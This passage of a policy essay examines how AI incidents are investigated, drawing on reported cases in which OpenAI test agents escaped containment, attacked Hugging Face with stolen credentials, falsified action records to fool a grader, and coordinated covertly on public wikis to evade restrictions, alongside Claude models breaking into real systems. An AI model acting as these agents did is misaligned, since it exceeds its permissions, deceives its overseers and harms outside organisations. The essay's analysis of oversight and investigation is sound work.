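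The same reasoning showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least a fifth of those in the sample were interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all those METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents that explained themselves wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. A written chain of thought alone cannot settle whether that amounts to intent.

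### How far the findings can be trusted

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

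GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about one in twenty of the attacking agents, so it was not independent of the incident it was used to analyse. METR acknowledges that its method would not have withstood deliberate deception by the model. The investigators spot-checked what they could and noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have caught one. The broad findings on scale are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the investigators could compare messages on the board with the runs that produced them. From this comparison, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board during the week of the attack.

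The data also changed during the inquiry. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much fuller set only on the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of what had happened and what the agents were after "shifted greatly" on that last visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days, the investigators would have finished with a materially different account and no way of knowing it. OpenAI deserves credit for asking them back, but the report's accuracy depended on the company choosing to do so.

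The inquiry left some questions unanswered. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know why.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time. It covers a longer period than METR's and gives much more detail about the security failures, including several that embarrass the company. It describes the alert on 27 June and the advice to let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, and concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

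It also recounts what happened after METR's window closed. On 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Another unreleased model, in a separate test, used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. This activity set off the alert that finally started OpenAI's response. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the main model and halted work on models derived from it.

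The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so nobody independent has reconciled the two reports where they differ. In METR's account of 10 July, an agent found two working credentials for Hugging Face, while in OpenAI's it found 14. There may be a simple explanation, and the number matters little. But the decision of 27 June matters a great deal, and OpenAI is the public's only source for it.

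CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped validate the key findings of OpenAI's report, but OpenAI describes it as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. A company is entitled to prepare for lawsuits, but experts who work for its lawyers owe their loyalty to the client, and US law often lets the client keep their work confidential. Hugging Face is a better check on the events it could observe, because it had its own logs and no reason to protect OpenAI.

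### The critics and the investigators' reply

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praised the researchers and OpenAI's decision to invite them, but found the limits of the inquiry more alarming than its findings. Three people had six days to investigate an incident involving more than a thousand agents. They could not use the model behind most of the activity, and they could examine only a period that began weeks after the agents first misbehaved and ended while the misbehaviour was still going on. The two journalists accepted that there might be good reasons for each restriction, but they objected that the company under investigation had chosen the investigators, decided what they saw, and would decide what to do about the results.

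A harsher criticism is that the report should not be called independent at all, because OpenAI could strike out passages and could decline to invite METR next time. If that criticism is right, calling the report independent mostly benefits OpenAI, which gets credit for outside scrutiny while keeping the power to limit it.

The investigators answered part of this in advance. They argued in their report that bringing in outsiders while the company's own inquiry is still under way is very valuable, and that OpenAI had been very forthcoming with data and answers. They wanted to avoid punishing a company for sharing bad news about itself. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive claims.

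That unusually candid admission supports much of the critics' case. METR took no fee, but it still had future invitations to lose, and a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical if the investigators had not been thinking about them.

METR compares its inquiry with a refusal by OpenAI, after which the public would probably still believe that the agents were after an answer key. The critics compare it with an inquiry that OpenAI could not refuse. Both comparisons are fair, and Cotra seems to accept the second as well, since she wrote after publication that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

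### The inquiry against the NTSB

The US National Transportation Safety Board conducts inquiries that their subjects can't refuse. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Federal law lets its investigators enter accident sites, inspect and copy records, and decide how to test components. The board can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and a federal court can enforce them.

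| Test | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigators? | OpenAI invited them. Fails | The Board assigns its own staff. Passes |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. Fails | The Board, which must establish the facts and the probable cause. Passes |
| Who controls access? | OpenAI selected and supplied the data, generously in the end. Fails | The Board, with subpoenas if necessary. Passes |
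| Who pays? | METR took no fee but used free computing from OpenAI. Mostly passes | Congress. Passes, unless the government is itself at fault |
| Who decides what the public may read? | METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could remove anything that was not public. Partly passes | The Board, within legal limits on trade secrets and cockpit recordings. Passes |

The arrangement partly passes on publication because METR had the right to describe the terms and made a statement about redactions. Without these, readers would not know how much OpenAI could remove. METR also received free computing credits, which it estimated were worth roughly $400,000. This payment looks to me like a smaller worry than the redactions because METR could not keep the credits as income. Still, the investigators could not have done the work without them, and OpenAI controlled how fast they could use them.

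An investigation can include a company's engineers and still be independent of the company. The NTSB routinely makes manufacturers and airlines parties to its investigations because it needs their knowledge, much as advisers are allowed under Annex 13. The NTSB itself makes the decisions about evidence and conclusions.

A body that is independent of companies may still not be independent of the government that funds it. When an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB had to investigate other parts of its own government, because the army and the body that runs the airspace are both federal. By its own account, the NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations in March. It held a three-day public hearing that summer and concluded the investigation at a public meeting about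 a year after the crash. An agency willing to criticize its own government in this way has earned some trust abroad. Even so, Brazil or Kenya might hesitate to rely on an American body alone if the United States regarded the developer as a strategic asset.

With the NTSB's powers, investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry could have interviewed the staff who let the run continue on 27 June, demanded the training records and continued past 13 July. They might also have required OpenAI to bring the main model back into use under supervision, but courts have had little occasion to decide how far a power to test aircraft parts would extend if a legislature copied it for AI. None of this was possible, because the NTSB investigates transport accidents and the United States has no equivalent for software.

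### Proposals for inquiries that a company cannot refuse

Arnold and Llerena have proposed a federal body to investigate AI incidents. For comparison, the president's 2026 budget request for the NTSB was $145 million, enough for 445 full-time staff (NTSB, 2025). An AI body could start much smaller, but it would need a large computing budget. A year of analysis at the rate of METR's six days would cost more than $20 million at OpenAI's prices. If the body accepted free computing from developers instead, it would give up part of its independence under the fourth test. If it could then run the analysis only on their machines, it would also give up part under the third.

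A less ambitious approach is to require the inquiry without creating an agency to conduct it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would extend the rules to models in training, testing and internal use, which would cover the agents in the Hugging Face case. California officials had said that the breach did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

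Two of the brief's other recommendations would help investigators directly. Developers would have to preserve specified data, so that an inquiry did not depend on what a company happened to keep, and governments would pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report candidly and early. Safe harbours address METR's worry about deterrence. A company that must accept an inquiry can still write less down or interpret a reporting threshold narrowly, and legal protection gives it less reason to do so. Whether a mandatory scheme met the five tests would depend largely on who picked the investigators. If the developer could hire them from an approved list, as companies hire their auditors, inquiries would still be mandatory, but the first and fourth tests would remain a problem.

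*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given at a hearing on 30 September, covered the breach and wider patterns across the industry. OpenAI's terms had kept the question of a broader pattern out of the inquiry, but a Senate subcommittee could still ask Painter, who is METR's president, about it.

The bills now before Congress deal more with learning about incidents and preventing them than with investigating them afterwards. PYMNTS reported in July that Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act concerns the reporting of high-risk incidents to the federal government. A reporting duty lets officials learn that an incident has happened, which they must know before they can investigate, but they need separate powers to find out why it happened. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan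 introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Trahan's revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these was law in early December 2026.

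Evaluators already working inside OpenAI would have been much more likely than three visitors to learn about the message board in May. But they would be awkward investigators after an incident, because their own conduct would be part of the inquiry if they had approved the test or overlooked the warning signs. European aviation law separates the investigating body from the regulator for this reason, and an American law that gave both jobs to one office in the Commerce Department would create the same conflict.

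### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The next voluntary inquiry had better terms. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic also announced that METR would investigate independently, with wide-ranging access that included transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two organisations could extend it.

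The scope and access were far wider than at OpenAI, although Anthropic still chose whom to invite and METR still depended on Anthropic's consent. The inquiry was useful even before it properly began. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff discovered a set that their earlier search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, but by September it considered the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning to be part of the cause. A company can evidently correct itself by looking again, but in July no outsider was in a position to object.

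If the eight weeks began in September, they ended in November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. There may simply have been an extension, since the agreement allowed for one and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

That autumn METR also published two reviews of parts of a general risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. They are easily mistaken for the missing report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

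Those terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data and could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The redaction terms did not prevent METR from publishing this disagreement. The improvement supports METR's argument that accepting imperfect terms can lead to better ones, though Anthropic could withdraw the new terms as easily as it granted them.

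A British case shows another way to avoid depending on the developer for evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had run the tests itself, so it could report the incident on 4 August from its own observations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report that the institute put on its website. Although it belonged to a foreign government, the institute had better access than the American researchers at OpenAI because it was present when the incident happened. It was less well placed to judge the causes impartially, since it had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time.

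## Which states could investigate an AI incident

A state harmed by an AI system that it neither built nor tested is usually in a weaker position than the British institute was with Claude Mythos 5. It can investigate anything that happens on its own territory, but it has no standing abroad, meaning that foreign governments and companies don't have to let it take part in an investigation. No treaty entitles it to obtain the developer's records or comment on another party's draft report.

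Under aviation rules, a state has standing in an investigation if the accident harmed it or if it has authority over someone who knows about the aircraft. The state where the accident happened, called the State of Occurrence, leads the investigation. It has the most reason to want an answer, and it usually controls much of the evidence because the wreckage is on its territory. A state harmed by an AI incident seldom has that much control over the evidence.

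### The aviation roles applied to AI

| Aviation role | Nearest counterpart in AI | What that state could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The state where the harm occurred | The victims, their logs and an account of their losses |
| State of the Operator | The state where the deployer is based | The instructions to the system and the deployer's own logs |
| State of Design | The state where the developer is based | The weights, the training records and often the transcripts |
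| State of Manufacture | The state of a company that adapted another company's model | Records of the further training |
| State of Registry | None | Nothing |
| None | The state where the model ran | The machines, and perhaps records of who rented them |

Of the roles in Annex 13, the State of Design applies best to AI. If a similar rule had covered the port example, the United States could have sent a representative to Kenya's inquiry, with the developer's engineors as advisers, and all of them would have had to share any relevant information they had. It would be better for the harmed state to lead the investigation and for the developer's state to secure the records on its behalf. American officials might argue that they should lead because only they can force the developer to open its files, but they would then be investigating a company that their own government may regard as a strategic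 asset.

Every civil aircraft has a single nationality, that of its State of Registry, which must take charge of the investigation if the aircraft crashes in the open ocean. A ship's flag serves the same purpose. An AI model has no nationality, so if nobody can say where the harm occurred, no state is responsible by default for investigating. Governments could create a register of powerful models, but developers might then look for a country with a lenient register, as shipowners do.

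The role of the country where the model ran is less clear. Annex 13 now treats a drone's remote pilot station as relevant evidence, and a data centre resembles one in some ways. However, a cloud company can move work between countries in moments, and the host government may not know what is running there. Its role should probably resemble that of a state that lends a laboratory to an air investigation. The lead state may limit that state's participation to the laboratory work.

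### The German-language wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter published on 4 September. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents set up backup pages.

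The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial at first. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI then confirmed the episode and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had not followed human intentions.

Accounts differ on other details. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts the number of posts at about 18,000, which may reflect a different way of counting. One security researcher considered the agents' tampering with the site an attempted hack, but OpenAI disagreed. Reuters later described the agents' wider use of such sites as closer to spam. The known damage to DseWiki was several hours of cleanup.

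Shared international records don't help date the episode. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with entries written by AI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. An investigator who relied on either date would look for the wrong model.

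Accounts also conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European authorities. On 7 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Both The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) took that report to be about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. Euractiv's account is probably right, because it is later and goes through the incidents one by one. The other outlets may have mistaken a remark about the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki.

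The site's use of German does not make Germany the State of Occurrence. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, lives in Austria and that Reuters could not reach its operator. The same swarm appears to have left messages on link shorteners run by universities in Tennessee and Toronto, on the personal sites of two Polish technology workers and on a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts teacher. Von Arx's group counted 23 such sites beyond those already known. At least four countries could therefore claim that some of the harm happened there, and Austria's claim to lead would rest mainly on where Leitner lives.

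OpenAI built and ran the agents, so the United States would be both State of Design and State of the Operator. The Azure addresses identify the cloud company, but they are not enough to establish which country the chips were in.

Volunteers investigated the incident. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, within hours of the Reuters story, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, set his own AI agent to search for the swarm's odd usernames and repeated phrases. His online group traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. The group could do this because the messages were public, but it could not get information held by OpenAI, such as the agents' instructions and the date when anyone at the company first noticed. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew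 of similar cases. The company refused to answer, according to Ryan, whose account appears in Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). An Austrian official who wrote to the company would probably have fared no better.

### Harm in many countries, and models that nobody runs centrally

Unlike a crash, an AI incident can happen in many countries at once. For example, an update to an AI assistant used by hospitals in forty countries could make it recommend wrong doses in all of them on the same afternoon. Annex 13 has no way to choose among forty States of Occurrence. Under the marine code, states should agree on a leader, but each may investigate alone if they can't. Here that could lead to forty requests for the same records and several incompatible explanations. It may take weeks to learn which country was hit worst, so having that country lead could delay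 the investigation, even if it sounds fair. A joint team with one agreed request for evidence seems more practical, and a developer might well prefer it.

Some harms can't be seen from any one country. An AI-written manipulation campaign may consist of thousands of messages across several countries that look trivial until someone puts them together, so no state would know it had an incident to investigate.

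Open-weight models change which states can obtain evidence. For example, someone in Vietnam could remove the safeguards from a French company's published model and run the altered copy on rented machines in Finland to defraud pensioners in Chile. France has authority over the company, but the company never receives transcripts. Chile can download and test the original without asking France, though that reveals little about the altered version. The inquiry then depends on finding the person in Vietnam, or on Finland seizing the machines before that person wipes them. Finland's role may therefore matter most, whereas it would be marginal if the company ran the model and kept the records.

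### What European law requires

The European Union is the closest thing to a foreign investigator that American developers have to answer. Its AI Act puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of general-purpose models for all 27 member states, so the office would not have to choose between Austria, Germany and Poland in the wiki case.

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that these providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of separate guidance for high-risk systems, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or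 malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" allows. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers may sign as a way to show that they comply, and which OpenAI has signed. They run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

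- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Nolan attributes the shortest and longest of these to Article 55 itself, but a developer that has not signed the Code only has to meet the vaguer standard. The Code also calls for a root cause analysis, which most reporting laws do not require.

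The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, but must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

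The AI Office used the first of these powers in October. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

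The companies have a serious argument that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never released the model that powered most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest, was already public. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters seem to have had planned field trials in mind rather than agents that escape from a laboratory test. Stanciuc's account suggests that officials may treat the breaches as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

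A Commission investigation is also an enforcement action, and a company facing a fine has reason to say as little as it can. The Act also doesn't give foreign experts a role in the investigation. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) presents this as a way for American officials to learn what the AI Office knows. It might help Kenya too, but only if Kenya first negotiated an arrangement and the Commission then chose to share.

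### Why the American state laws probably missed the breach

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. In California's text, these are theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the losses were far below $1 billion.

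The fourth category requires no injury and applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena, writing days after OpenAI's disclosure, were unsure about each of these conditions. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI, or just using every means to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to prove.

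METR found in August that the agents had tried to fool the automated grader, which strengthened the case that they had used deception. OpenAI could answer that the grader was never switched on, so there was no monitoring to subvert. The point about catastrophic risk would remain either way, and California officials said the breach fell below their threshold.

OpenAI did notify the EU, where the threshold is lower. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and doesn't require proof of deception or a risk of mass casualties. But the company may interpret its European duty narrowly. In May its agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, where researchers said they had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information. The Commission told Euractiv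 it had received no formal report about RubyGems.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that under the state laws, a company must determine whether its model deceived it before it knows whether to report, although reports are supposed to help answer such questions. A report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Some state laws also restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of models, so a regulator in Illinois could have information that a foreign investigator needs but be unable to share it.

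OpenAI has responded by voluntarily disclosing more. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports are useful to foreign governments, but OpenAI decides what goes into them.

### Proposals for action across borders

Officials first need a way to decide which incidents concern other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, sets out eight criteria to apply in order. Two filters come first. AI must have been a cause, and the incident must not fall into an excluded area such as military use. The military exclusion has a precedent in the Chicago Convention, which leaves out military aircraft, but it removes some of the incidents that other countries would most like to understand.

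Officials would next check the incident against a short list of events that call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, officials would ask whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern and then rate the harm on a five-level scale. A case below the severity threshold could still qualify if containing it required several countries, or if it did irreversible harm beyond the country affected. Near misses would justify an alert if they exposed a weakness that other developers might share.

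By these criteria, the wiki would have justified at least an alert. The damage was slight, but agents had found a way to coordinate on the open internet against their instructions, and weeks later other OpenAI agents used a shared message board to organise the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the wiki also counted as loss of control, because OpenAI seems to have been able to stop the agents once staff noticed them.

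Someone would have had to raise an alert, and Gomez and Machado stress that a trigger works only if the person responsible for it can see the relevant facts. In this case, the wiki's moderator saw strange edits, while OpenAI had the transcripts. Their framework also ends with the decision to respond, so governments would still have to decide who investigates.

Common reporting would make that easier. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes an OECD framework meant to let countries exchange incident reports in a standard form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices for such systems, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. Most current laws cover the first two in far more detail than what happens after a report, which is when an investigation would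 take place.

National AI institutes already have some of the necessary skills. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and members have tested models together. Members could agree on how to preserve logs or rerun an incident, and Kenya could ask the others for help that it could not afford to buy. But the network has no power to demand evidence, and an institute that depends on a developer for early access to its models has the same problem as METR.

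The British government wants a political agreement first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. The announced themes would support cross-border investigations, but they do not settle which state would lead one or what a developer would have to hand over.

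### A treaty on the model of Annex 13

The best argument for a treaty is that it would serve the countries that build AI as well as those that only use it. Without one, a harmed state will still investigate, but with partial evidence, and may blame or ban a model that was not at fault. Under a rule modeled on Annex 13, the developer's country could check the evidence and put its objections on record. Countries that export AI also import it, so they too will want answers from other governments when a foreign model is involved in an incident.

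Rival states can probably cooperate on such investigations, as they have in aviation. American investigators helped read the recorders of a Boeing airliner that crashed in China in 2022, when relations between the two countries were poor. The aviation system also did not need every major power at the start. ICAO adopted Annex 13 in 1951, and the Soviet Union did not join until 1970.

The strongest objection is that rival states will not let each other inspect their leading AI companies. Anyone who leaves with a model's weights has the model, whereas a foreign engineer can examine a broken turbine blade without learning how to manufacture the engine. The most capable models can also break into computer networks, so the US government would probably see a Chinese request to inspect one as an intelligence operation, and the Chinese government would see an American request the same way. China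 could insist on taking part in the 2022 investigation on its own terms because the wreckage was in China. A state harmed by an AI agent has no comparable leverage over the developer's country, which can sign the treaty and still send very little.

Starting the treaty without the rival states would also leave a larger gap than it did in 1951. Soviet airliners flew mostly over the Soviet Union and its allies, but an AI agent run from a country outside the treaty can reach a port in Kenya as easily as one run from a member country.

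This objection seems decisive against any treaty that gives rival governments the weights or free access to a developer's systems. It is much weaker against duties to notify the harmed country quickly, preserve the logs and transcripts, answer written questions and publish the other side's objections. Allies could adopt these duties first, using confidentiality arrangements like those in Article 78(5). Preserving evidence is probably the most urgent duty, because states can argue later about who may read a transcript, but only if the developer has kept it.

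## What counts as the cause of an AI incident

Investigators can have all the records they need and still disagree about the cause. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed about five minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators from Ethiopia, the United States and France worked from the same recorder data and agreed on most of what happened, but they disagreed about how much the aircraft's software and the crew had each contributed to the crash. An AI incident could easily lead to a similar dispute, with one country blaming the model and another blaming the people who set its task.

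### Four meanings of "cause"

A but-for cause is anything without which the event would not have happened. Courts like the test because it is simple, but an investigator who applied it strictly would have to list far too many causes. For example, the airline's decision not to cancel Flight 302 would count as a cause of the crash. The test can also miss a real cause when something else would have produced the same event. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, two of its agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test environment. If OpenAI had caught the first, the second would have carried on, so the first agent was not a but-for cause of the escape. With about 1,200 agents in the operation, the same may be true of any one of them. Investigators then have to apply the test to something the agents had in common, such as the model or the type of task.

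A probable cause is what investigators conclude most likely led to the incident. "Probable" describes how sure they are, not how much each cause mattered. They can name several causes, and they choose which to name partly by judging their importance.

A contributing factor does not have to pass the but-for test. Ethiopia's investigators thought congested radio traffic might have kept the first officer from noticing the aircraft's excessive speed, though nobody could show that he would have saved the flight on a quieter frequency.

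A root cause is an underlying condition that will keep causing failures until someone changes it. Investigators have to choose how far back to look. For example, a faulty sensor may cause a crash because the design relied on a single sensor, and the company may have accepted that design because of how it assessed risks. Safety investigators usually trace the causes back as far as they can find something that a company or regulator could fix.

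### Ethiopian Airlines 302

*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), describes the sequence. Just after lift-off, the left sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air began to give false readings. It soon showed 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to the same reading.

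The captain raised the nose with the electric trim for two seconds after MCAS first activated and for nine seconds during the second activation. The crew then cut off the electric trim, which made a third activation harmless. They tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, but it would not move. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more shortly before the final dive.

The flight data recorder had no channel for MCAS or for the cut-out switches. Investigators inferred both from other readings, such as the position of the flaps and how fast the stabiliser moved, and decoded the data with a Boeing document supplied by the American NTSB. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, read out the recorder under Ethiopian authority, with the NTSB and Boeing taking part. This joint work probably explains why the three countries disagreed so little about the sequence of events.

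Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the most probable cause was "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", triggered by the false sensor reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces this finding and the ten contributing factors, all of which concern MCAS or the training and information that Boeing provided. The investigators also examined the crew's actions and explained them largely by what Boeing had told pilots. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active, against the stall procedure. The investigators suggested that he was following Boeing's general advice to use automation in an emergency, or that he had misread a bulletin that seemed to say the problem arose only in manual flight.

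The BEA objected that this account was incomplete, especially for the minute and a half before MCAS first activated. In its comments on the final report, the BEA asked for five more contributing factors. Four concerned the crew: they had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, the captain had insisted on using the autopilot, and the crew had used too little electric trim and left the engines at take-off thrust. The fifth concerned the airline, which had sent pilots the new information about MCAS through an electronic document system that could not check whether they had understood it. The BEA did not ask Ethiopia to remove MCAS from the list. The NTSB also complained of too little attention to human performance.

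The but-for test does not single out one cause, because the flight would probably have survived without MCAS and might also have survived if the crew had trimmed fully and reduced thrust. Ethiopia had good reason to emphasize the software, because MCAS had already contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX less than five months earlier, with a different crew and airline. A software fix would also protect later flights whose pilots made the same mistakes. But that doesn't justify leaving the crew and the airline out of the contributing factors altogether, since listing one more thing that somebody could improve does little harm in an investigation meant to prevent another accident.

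Experiments did not resolve the disagreement either. According to AeroInside, the investigators tried the trim wheel in a simulator and on a test rig at 340 knots and again at 220, with the stabiliser equally far out of position. The wheel was extremely hard to turn at both speeds. Ethiopia concluded that the captain's pull on the control column, not the speed, had jammed it. The BEA still held that excessive speed, combined with too little trim, had made the forces unmanageable. Both agencies also noted that pilots in the simulator found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. Those pilots knew what they were there to test, which weakens this as evidence against the captain.

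Each country had an interest in the answer. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the US government had certified the aircraft. France is home to Boeing's main rival, so the BEA had less obvious reason to shift blame away from Boeing, although a French company co-owns the maker of the engines. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB therefore counts for more than the NTSB's objection would have alone.

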